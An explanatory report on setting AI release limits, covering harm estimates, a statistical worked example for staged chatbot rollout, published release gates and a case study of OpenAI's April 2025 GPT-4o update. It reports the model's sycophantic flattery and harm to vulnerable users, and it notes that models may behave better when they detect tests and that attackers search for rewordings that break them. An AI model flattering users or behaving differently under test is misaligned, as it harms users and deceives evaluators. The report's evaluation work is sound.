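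A bigger problem is that the total barely depends on the model. If the model had failed all ten simulated attacks, public access would still add $49.9 billion, because the calculation would still assume that AI increases phishing, fraud and other simple attacks by 10% to 20%. By this calculation, a developer could not have given the public access to even a model with little hacking ability. The ceiling is very small compared with the baseline. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that a 0.2% rise in cybercrime would cost $1 billion. A forum post, *is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, makes the same objection to fixed dollar limits. If cybercrime costs more than a trillion dollars a year, a 1% gain in attackers' productivity would exceed a $10 billion limit, and ordinary software improvements might do that too.

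AI also helps defenders, but the calculation doesn't include this benefit. Even if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from the two least skilled groups of attackers, $18.25 billion would remain, so including the benefit would not be enough on its own to justify public access.

The result for vetted access depends on the multipliers, and would exceed the $1 billion ceiling if they were a little more than three times as high. There is some reason to doubt both the size of the multipliers and how they vary with attacker skill. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records, who generally thought that refusals and other safeguards would mainly hinder less skilled attackers. Anterola and colleagues assume the opposite for public access with safety filters, using a multiplier of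 0.60 for the least skilled attackers and 0.45 for the most skilled.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that crime data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI. A company widening access in stages therefore could not rely on damage totals to decide when to stop, and would need more direct signs of misuse. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for AI-generated code in malware samples and following what criminals say about AI tools on their forums.

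### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues applied the same equation to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties, but did not calculate a number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no usable record for any of the three factors. Without the kind of crime data that can correct a phishing estimate, researchers can only compare an estimate for an attack that has never happened with other experts' opinions.

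They divide an attack into six stages: choosing an agent, obtaining it, enhancing it, preparing it for use, releasing it and evading detection. An attacker has to complete all of them, so the chance of success is again the product of the chances at each stage. AI currently helps most with the stages that depend on information. Suppose it doubled the chance of planning an attack well, from 40% to 80%, while the chance of completing the remaining stages was one in 100,000. The overall chance would double too, but only from four to eight in a million. How much that matters depends on how many people would try, which nobody knows. Laboratory automation and AI tools for designing proteins could also make the physical stages easier.

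The available experiments show why each stage needs a separate estimate. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a randomised study of 153 people found that access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks related to making a virus, though novices with access made slightly more progress. In another study, on biological tasks done at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A developer could find these results reassuring or alarming, depending on which stage it thinks limits attackers.

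Larger studies of actual weapons development are rare, expensive and legally difficult, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and developers withhold some results because they are sensitive. Evidence of this kind was still lacking in November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's new model, Beam, was more helpful than an existing model, Kimi K3, to novices planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The participants only wrote plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory. Reflection used the result as one input to its assessment of Beam's risk.

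Researchers can still produce a number if they accept more guesswork. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a simple model from historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. Anterola and colleagues want experts to estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack separately, with margins of error, before anyone sets a limit, but nobody has yet collected those estimates. Their threshold would apply if AI multiplied the overall chance of success by a preset factor, such as two, by helping at the stages that now stop attackers.

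### Whether risk estimates should decide releases

A limit on expected harm is one kind of *risk threshold*, which caps how likely and how severe a harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. A capability threshold can be too strict if few criminals could get the model, or too lax if many could. Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers in the same unit and spend its safety budget where it does the most good.

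They still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a given ability could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed that level. Their main reason is that tests of ability are much more reliable than estimates of risk. There are few past AI incidents on which to base risk estimates, and the estimates are least reliable for rare, extreme events.

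The other reason is that a company can have an incentive to bias its estimate, even if it fixed its ceiling in advance. In the calculation above, a developer keen to offer vetted access could defend a multiplier of 0.009 for medium-skilled attackers as easily as one of 0.03, and the choice could decide the result. Koessler and colleagues suggest outside assessors as one protection. They also propose milder consequences for crossing a risk threshold, such as a duty to inform the board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

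A company can also choose the baseline, comparing its model either with a world without AI or with an existing model, as Reflection did with Kimi K3. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Anterola and colleagues follow this advice and say that their calculation should inform capability thresholds, not decide releases. But it cannot yet inform thresholds, because even a model that fails every simulated attack exceeds the ceiling under public access. The calculation therefore cannot identify the level of ability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. They justify their proposed capability threshold separately. It would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete the whole simulated attack, which no model had done before 2026. To keep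 one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, but with their statistical method, a single success is enough to put it there.

This experience supports Koessler and colleagues' caution. The most useful result of the calculation is the list of things to audit, which would still be useful even if every dollar figure changed.

Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to decide how much harm a model's benefits justify. The $1 billion ceiling takes no account of benefits. Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit for a more beneficial technology, and would have rules about which harms count. Such rules would also partly answer the objection about ordinary software. They think regulators have a better claim than companies to make these choices, since the public bears the risk.

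### Rare catastrophes

Very different dangers can also have the same expected harm. A model that caused a million extra frauds a year, costing $1,000 each, would have an expected harm of $1 billion a year. So would a model that created a 1% yearly chance of a single $100 billion attack. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when a few extreme losses could outweigh all the others, the average does not describe what matters. It cites nuclear regulators, who require several layers of protection and an explicit analysis of uncertainty instead of judging a plant by its expected outcome.

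An average can hide the risk of a very costly attack, such as one by a computer worm. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and the most damaging kind destroys data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the NotPetya worm of 2017 cost about $10 billion and that a worse version could have cost about $100 billion. They asked experts and forecasters to imagine openly available AI that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit within three months. The median expert put the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the figure without such AI. The median forecaster's estimate tripled to 15%. These figures are rough, as they come from a survey with 17 to 21 respondents in each round, but even the forecasters' estimate implies that such AI would raise the chance by about 10 percentage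 points.

At $10 billion per worm, that extra chance would add $1 billion to the expected harm. This would raise Anterola and colleagues' total for open weights, $135.8 billion, by less than 1%. Their own figures make such an event very unlikely. In the pathway where a success costs $10 billion, open weights would lead to one extra success in about 2,000 years. The two studies assume different abilities and attacks, but Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an openly released model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would fit their scenario.

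One remedy is to set separate limits for harms of different sizes. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators do this much more often than they limit a single expected value, at least for deaths. The Dutch nuclear industry allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. Each time the number of deaths grows tenfold, the allowed probability falls a hundredfold. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

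A limit on total yearly damage would still be useful for cybercrime, because most of it comes from many small attacks that rules about single catastrophes don't cover. A developer could also add a Dutch-style limit for large attacks. If it accepted a 1% yearly chance of causing an extra $1 billion attack, it would accept only a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 billion one. The forecasters' extra 10 percentage points would be a thousand times that 0.01% limit.

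## From test results to a permitted number of users: a worked example

If a developer can count how often a failure it fears occurs in tests, it can set a ceiling on such failures and calculate from the results how many users to allow, without putting a price on harm. The release rule below illustrates this for one kind of failure, using made-up numbers. It is not any company's policy.

### An illustrative release rule

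Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose chatbot. The critical slice is conversations with users at risk of suicide, which make up 0.15% of traffic. A severe failure is a reply that clinicians would judge likely to push such a user closer to self-harm. Before testing, the company sets its severe-harm ceiling at an average of two severe failures a week. It then runs 3,000 test conversations representative of those at-risk users have, and finds no severe failures.

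If the true failure rate is p, each test has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, and n independent tests are all clean with a chance of (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 tests the bound is 0.0998%, or about one failure in 1,000.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small rates ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when a side effect has not appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group, which are the medical equivalent of a critical slice. The rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high bound even for a harmless drug. *Statistical design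 considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends keeping open the option of using a confidence level other than 95%, in which case the 3 is replaced by another number, such as 4.6 for 99% confidence.

The bound then determines the exposure:

permitted conversations per week = ceiling ÷ (slice's share of traffic × upper bound)

With these numbers, the limit is 2 ÷ (0.0015 × 0.000998), or about 1.3 million conversations. About 2,000 of those would be with at-risk users, and at one failure in 1,000 the model would fail in two of them. At 99% confidence the limit would be about 870,000.

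*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same relationship in the other direction, multiplying the number of queries by the measured failure rate to predict the number of failures. It repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds any other answer that should have been a refusal, and the third also adds gibberish. The definition affects both the predicted totals and how the models compare. A ceiling of two failures a week therefore means little until the company has written down what counts as a failure.

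If one of the 3,000 tests had failed, the company would look for the failure rate at which the chance of at most one failure is 5%. That rate is 0.158%, which would reduce the permitted exposure to about 840,000 conversations a week. Two failures would reduce it to about 640,000.

As long as there are no failures, each test adds about 445 conversations a week to the limit, so reaching 100 million a week would take about 225,000 tests without a failure. At that scale, 150,000 conversations a week would be with at-risk users, and the ceiling would allow only one failure in every 75,000 of those.

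One objection is that a fixed limit on the number of failures penalises popular products, which also help more people. A ceiling on the failure rate alone would avoid this, but it would allow a model that passed to have any number of users, and so any number of failures. A better objection is that the rule ignores the model already in service. If the old model fails twice as often as the new one, every week of delay in replacing it adds failures. A company could meet this objection by counting both models' failures against one ceiling.

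### What each result allows

Companies usually test with a launch size in mind. At 1 million conversations a week, about 1,500 would be with at-risk users, so a ceiling of two failures a week allows a failure rate of 0.133% in those conversations. The model passes if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at or below 0.133%. It fails if the lower bound, the lowest rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence, is above 0.133%. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

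| Planned conversations a week | Highest acceptable failure rate | Pass, in 3,000 tests | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.133% | No failures | 1 to 8 failures | 9 or more |
| 5 million | 0.027% | Not possible | 0 to 2 failures | 3 or more |
| 100 million | 0.0013% | Not possible | No failures | 1 or more |

If the model passes, the company can launch it at the planned size. If the result is inconclusive, the company can run more tests or launch at the smaller size the upper bound allows. For example, if the company planned for 5 million conversations and the tests were clean, it could start with 1.3 million. If the model fails, the company can't launch at the planned size and sends the model back for repair.

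The company also needs a minimum launch size, because the formula always permits some conversations. Even after nine failures, it would allow about 250,000 a week. If the company decided in advance not to release a model limited to fewer than 500,000 conversations a week, four failures in 3,000 tests would stop the launch.

After engineers repair the model, its earlier clean test results no longer count in full, because they came from a different version. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a strict practice for nuclear reactor safety systems, in which engineers take the system offline after any failure, fix it and begin a new series of tests.

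### Widening access with evidence from use

Few companies could write 225,000 realistic test conversations about suicide, but a company can also use careful early use as evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. Airliners of the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might number only about 1,000. That many tests cannot support confidence in an aircraft type over its whole life, but they can support confidence in a small fleet for its first six months. If those months pass without failures, they support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this argument for driverless cars, called "confidence bootstrapping".

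Suppose the chatbot company launches at 1 million conversations a week, a little under its limit, and sees no severe failures in four weeks. About 6,000 of the conversations in those four weeks were with at-risk users. Together with the 3,000 tests, they make 9,000 cases without a severe failure, so the limit rises to about 4 million a week. Four more weeks without a severe failure, at 4 million a week, would raise it to about 15 million, and another four at 15 million would raise it to about 54 million. If there were still no severe failures, the company could pass 100 million a week 16 weeks after launch.

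Gathering this evidence exposes real people to possible severe harm. If the failure rate were equal to the first upper bound, the first four weeks would include about six severe failures. The company would have to investigate each one it found, and it should decide in advance how many in one week would trigger a rollback. An average of two failures a week produces five or more in about one week in 19, so five in a week would be good evidence that the model had exceeded the ceiling.

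This calculation assumes that the company notices every failure. If its monitor catches only half, a conversation that fails with probability p raises an alarm with probability p/2, so 6,000 conversations without an alarm provide only as much evidence as 3,000 tests without a failure. The limit after four weeks would then be about 2.7 million instead of 4 million. The monitor's detection rate is also an estimate. If the company planted 100 staged failures and the monitor caught 50, the lower confidence bound on that rate would be about 41%, and the limit would fall to about 2.4 million. This last figure depends on two separate 95% bounds, so the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%.

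If a second monitor also catches half of the failures, the two together catch three-quarters if their mistakes are unrelated, but still only half if they have the same blind spots. Srivastava would have the company assume the worst case until it had evidence that the mistakes were unrelated. This caution seems right, because companies often build monitors from similar models and training data.

### What the bound leaves out

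The calculation accounts only for the uncertainty from running a limited number of tests. Other problems can matter more, and the effects of a few are simple to calculate.

| Problem with the 3,000 clean tests | Equivalent number of good tests | Permitted conversations a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1.3 million |
| The grader misses a fifth of failures | 2,400 | 1.1 million |
| Real conversations go wrong three times as often | 1,000 | 450,000 |
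| The tests are 300 scenarios, each reworded ten times | As few as 300 | 130,000 |
| All three problems at once | As few as 80 | 36,000 |

*Unrepresentative tests.* A test set of short, clear messages would miss failures that appear only after an hour of conversation. It could also miss failures that depend on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the models they were testing. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings. The share of traffic made up of at-risk conversations is also an estimate. If it were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, the permitted exposure would halve.

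*Clustered tests.* Ten rewordings of one scenario provide more evidence than one test only if the model's answers to them vary. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence makes little difference at first, but can make an assessment very optimistic as clean tests accumulate. In some of its examples, further clean tests eventually lower the confidence an assessor should have. One explanation is that a very long clean run may be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that this effect disappears if the system might have no faults. Having no faults is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system, but hardly for a language model.

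A grader that misses failures makes the model look safer than it is. False alarms have the opposite effect. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, it would report about three failures in 3,000 tests of a model that never failed, which would cut the permitted exposure to about 520,000. Human experts can correct this by reviewing every flagged reply, which takes little work when there are only a few. Finding missed failures is harder because someone has to review a sample of the replies that the grader passed.

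The bound applies to ordinary users, who take the model's first answer. It does not cover people who search for failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would fail at least once for about 5% of users who tried 50 independent rewordings, and for about 63% of attackers who tried 1,000. Attackers also share what works. Srivastava points out that the number of attempts changes in response to the system and its safeguards, so a test result holds only for the amount of effort the testers put in.

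If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, clean results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, however many there are.

More tests of the same kind would not fix any of these problems. A company could allow for them by dividing its limit by a safety factor, but it would have to choose the factor before seeing the results. If it expected all three problems in the table, a factor of about 37 would be appropriate, and a factor of two would barely help.

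### Looking at the results more than once

Test results usually arrive in batches, and the company will want to look at each one. These extra looks do not raise the error rate if the company's rule requires zero failures at sample sizes fixed in advance. A model can complete 3,000 tests without a failure only if it had none in the first 1,000, so looking after 1,000 does not give a dangerous model another way to pass. The same is true of the schedule for widening access. For any failure rate, there is a first step that would allow too many users, and a model with that rate has at most a 5% chance of reaching that step without a failure. Later steps require the same clean record plus more clean tests, so they do not increase that chance.

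The protection weakens each time the company starts again after a failure without really changing the model. Each new test series would give a model right at the limit another 5% chance of passing, and ten series would give it a 40% chance of passing at least once.

A zero-failure rule can also reject models that meet the ceiling. A model that failed once in 100,000 at-risk conversations would cause 1.5 failures a week at 100 million conversations, which is below the ceiling, but it would have only about a one in ten chance of passing 225,000 test cases without a failure. The company may therefore want to allow some failures. Unlike under a zero-failure rule, checking the results repeatedly would then raise the chance of approving a model that exceeds the ceiling.

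Under the plan for 1 million conversations a week, the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate falls to the acceptable rate after about 2,250 tests with no failures, 3,560 with one, 4,720 with two, and so on. The company might keep testing until the model reaches one of these marks. A model whose true failure rate equals the acceptable rate has a 5% chance of passing at the first mark. If it misses, it can still pass at the second, which raises its total chance to 7.6%. With six marks, allowing up to five failures, the chance is about 13%. Although each bound is correct on its own, the total chance exceeds 5% because the company uses whichever bound happens to be favourable.

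Software companies have met the same problem in canary releases, which expose a small share of users to a new version and compare them with users of the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix, hoping to catch faults early, repeatedly ran statistical tests designed for a single use, which caused false alarms about harmless updates. In a release gate, where the company is testing whether it may proceed, repeated testing of this kind lets dangerous models through.

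The simplest fix is to divide the permitted error among the planned looks. With three looks, each gets a third of the 5%, and the bound from 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.100% to 0.136%. This lowers the permitted exposure from 1.3 million to about 980,000. The lower limit applies even if the company never sees a failure, because its plan allowed it to tolerate some.

If the company doesn't know how many times it will look, it can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct together with the stated confidence, however long testing continues. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed general methods for building them. One simple construction, in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), gives the look after n tests an error allowance of

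δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

where δ is the total allowance, such as 5%. The allowances shrink fast enough that they add up to δ even if testing never ends. The interval then extends √(ln(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n) on either side of the observed rate.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower interval in a rule with the same three outcomes as the worked example. Testing stops when the interval is entirely below or entirely above the limit, and otherwise continues. It can continue for a very long time if the true rate is close to the limit. Lindon and colleagues dealt with this in canary tests by adding a second stopping rule, which ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

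These simple formulas are too cautious to be useful for rare failures. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, and the one in *Chance-Constrained Inference* gives 3.2%, compared with 0.1% for a single planned look. At 3.2%, the chatbot company could serve only about 41,000 conversations a week. The bounds are so high because the formulas allow for as much random variation as an event that happens half the time, and rare failures vary much less. Howard and colleagues also derive a version that uses the observed variation, which should give a tighter bound here. For a company with a few scheduled reviews, dividing the allowed error probability among them is easier and loosens the bound only slightly.

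### Published rules of this form

Several published release rules resemble the worked example. The closest are SAGE, from July 2026, and Srivastava's R-BED, from November.

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) sorts severe risks into six domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, violence, fraud, disinformation and harassment. Each domain has its own limit, and a model is eligible for release only if its risk bound is at or below the limit in all six. The developer also needs independent approval and working access controls, monitoring, rollback and security. Any finding that blocks release must be resolved first. A signed document records all of this for one exact version of the system. The permission expires on a set date, and any important change to the system cancels it.

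Eslamimehr's experiments tested much less than this. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each received 84 prompts. Other language models then graded the answers, but only 449 of 1,588 grading attempts succeeded, and two of the ten models had no graded answers on chemical and biological risks. The other eight scored between 0 and 0.033 for harmful compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model received 36 direct harmful requests across the six domains, an average of six per domain. By the formula above, six tests without a failure leave an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. Eslamimehr therefore warns that the results cannot show that any model's failure rate is negligible. Software also checked two small formal models of the procedure, with nine and eight states, and confirmed that they permit no release without the required conditions, but nobody has used the gate on a real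 release.

R-BED goes a step beyond counting failures. Srivastava breaks the expected loss from one use of a system into three factors:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

Safeguards often reduce the share of failures that cause harm without changing how often failures occur. In an invented example, an AI agent fails in 4% of sessions, and 80% of its failures cause harm, with an average severity of 60 units. The expected loss is 1.92 units per session. Adding a check on the company's server cuts the share of failures that cause harm to 1%. The agent still fails in 4% of sessions, but the expected loss falls to 0.028 units per session, even though the average severity rises to 70 because the remaining harms are the larger ones.

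Srivastava's main example is also invented. A customer-service agent must not pay refunds above a set amount, and the safety claim passes if the upper bound on the success rate of attempts to force such a refund is no more than 10%. None of 25 attempts succeeds, but the upper bound is 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. The company then adds an independent check on its server, and an independent reviewer makes 60 attempts, none of which succeeds. The upper bound falls to 6.0%, and the claim passes. The agent still gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because there is no evidence from realistic use for a stricter claim, that it never completes an unauthorised refund.

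The only check of R-BED so far is a script that reproduces the arithmetic of this example. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses that others would need to test. One is that the rules would block releases that experts consider unsupported, but few that they consider well supported.

For refunds, a company can easily measure the second factor, the chance that a failure causes harm, by forcing failures in an isolated copy of the system and counting how many payments go through. It cannot run such a test on people at risk of suicide, so the worked example counts every severe failure as causing harm. This is cautious but avoids guessing what a user did next.

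Neither SAGE nor R-BED turns a bound into a number of users, and Srivastava's 5% pilot is a judgement, not a calculated figure. The exposure formula could supply the missing step in both SAGE and R-BED.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) sets its release thresholds without such a calculation. They came from pilot runs, as a compromise between stability and speed of release, whereas SAGE and R-BED start from the risk. The gate requires a safety pass rate of at least 95%, which the paper calls "near-zero tolerance" for guardrail failures. The system it tests is an assistant for marketing analysis, where most failures would be minor. In the suicide example, a 5% failure rate at 1 million conversations a week would mean 75 severe failures.

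*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), written for systems that answer questions using a company's documents, has two rules worth borrowing. Missing evidence can lead to a human review or a verdict of "not evaluable", but never to a pass. Any critical failure on a fixed list, such as leaking personal data, blocks a release, even if someone has mistakenly set that check to "observe only". The first rule would have mattered in Eslamimehr's experiment, where most of the grading attempts failed.

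### Estimating failures too rare to see

A company that cannot run 225,000 tests may be able to learn more from each one. Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on each query's *elicitation probability*, its chance of producing the bad behaviour. They calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, or by repeating the query many times.

They then looked only at the ten riskiest queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest values follow a regular pattern. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plotted it against the logarithm of the share of queries that were at least as risky. The points fall close to a straight line, which the researchers extended to much larger numbers of queries.

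For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The line then predicts a chance of about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer could therefore forecast the danger without having observed any failures.

The forecasts are less dependable than a confidence bound. Jones and colleagues' test of misuse covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When forecasting the riskiest query, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, because a minority of the forecasts were far off. If the true failure rate is ten times the forecast, the safe number of conversations is a tenth of the calculated one. The researchers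 also drew their test queries and their simulated users' queries from the same source, tested at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and did not include attackers who adapt. They suggest also using the method for monitoring after release. That may be its best use in a staged release, since a developer who saw the worst-case probability rising could stop the next step before anyone was hurt.

Sampling the same question thousands of times takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer that generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often, then weighted its answers to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth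 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors usually lack. The reduction in samples may also differ for large models in long conversations, which Angell and colleagues did not test.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) estimates the chance of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. An outside auditor could use the method because it needs only the model's answers. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an endless one. The chance of an endless answer is then one in 1,000. At each stage the method makes small changes to the worst prompts found so far, so it needs far fewer attempts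 than random testing, in some cases only 200. Eshra and colleagues tried it on ten open-weight models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Eshra and colleagues measured only answers that ran on too long or repeated themselves, which waste computing power but rarely hurt anyone. The severity of such answers is easy to grade because a computer can count words. A similar scale for replies to a suicidal user would need a grader that could reliably rank bad replies from slightly careless to dangerous. The prompts come from a mathematical procedure, not from users, and Eshra and colleagues say that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur after release. A company could use these probabilities to compare two models, but could not use them in the exposure formula.

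Researchers also need a fair way to compare these methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently and still works when a method reports a probability of exactly zero. The chatbot company would delay a release or waste auditors' time if it overestimated the risk, and would admit too many users if it underestimated it.

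## GPT-4o in April 2025: why a good average should not cancel a failed test

In the worked example, one critical slice was judged on its own. A real developer also has results for everything else the model does, and when those are good, it is tempting to let them outweigh a warning. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days.

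### The update and the rollback

The update combined several changes intended to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and newer data. This kind of training uses reward signals, scores that push a model towards some answers and away from others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that an answer went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

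Before launch, the model did well on offline tests, which are prepared sets of questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that several candidate versions reached this stage and that users preferred the answers of one, known inside the company as HH. Users were also more likely to come back to it daily, which had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

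According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Their account relies on three unnamed employees, while OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague. In both accounts, people whose job was to judge the model's tone objected before the launch.

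OpenAI's launch process did not measure sycophancy, although the company's own published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. The company saw its choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later described this as the wrong call. It could also have postponed the launch long enough to write a test for what the testers had noticed.

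The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

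More stages would not necessarily have prevented this. The A/B test was already a small first stage, and the update passed it. A second stage with ten times as many users would probably have produced the same result if OpenAI had again judged it by approval and return visits, because flattery can raise both. But with a slower rollout, the complaints that revealed the problem could have arrived while fewer people had the update.

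The rollback was also only a partial fix. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was itself too sycophantic. The company again let good general results outweigh a known fault, because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by returning to an older version.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to block a launch, on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It did not say how bad a score or how strong an objection would have to be to stop a release, though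 it has since withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over regressions. The commercial pressure continued, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### How many users were at risk

Sycophancy that is only a nuisance to someone planning a café is dangerous to someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many of its users might be in such a state.

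| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, while the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit ones. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people a week.

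The estimates are rough because the signs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the messages with signs of suicidal thinking and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 500 messages in a million contain such signs, it will catch 450 of them and wrongly flag almost 10,000 others. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. A company using the exposure formula from the worked example would also need the share of *conversations* that involve a crisis, which neither column gives.

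Later reporting shows that some vulnerable users came to serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The HH version cannot account for all of these cases, since it was in general use for only a few days. One California teenager, Adam Raine, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update, and died in April. A crisis during a conversation does not prove that the chatbot caused it, but journalists are unlikely to have found every case.

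Lawsuits followed, and a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By December the number had grown to 33, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. OpenAI argues that the stricter rules of product liability do not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The cases concern more than the April update, and one is about a boy who died a year after it.

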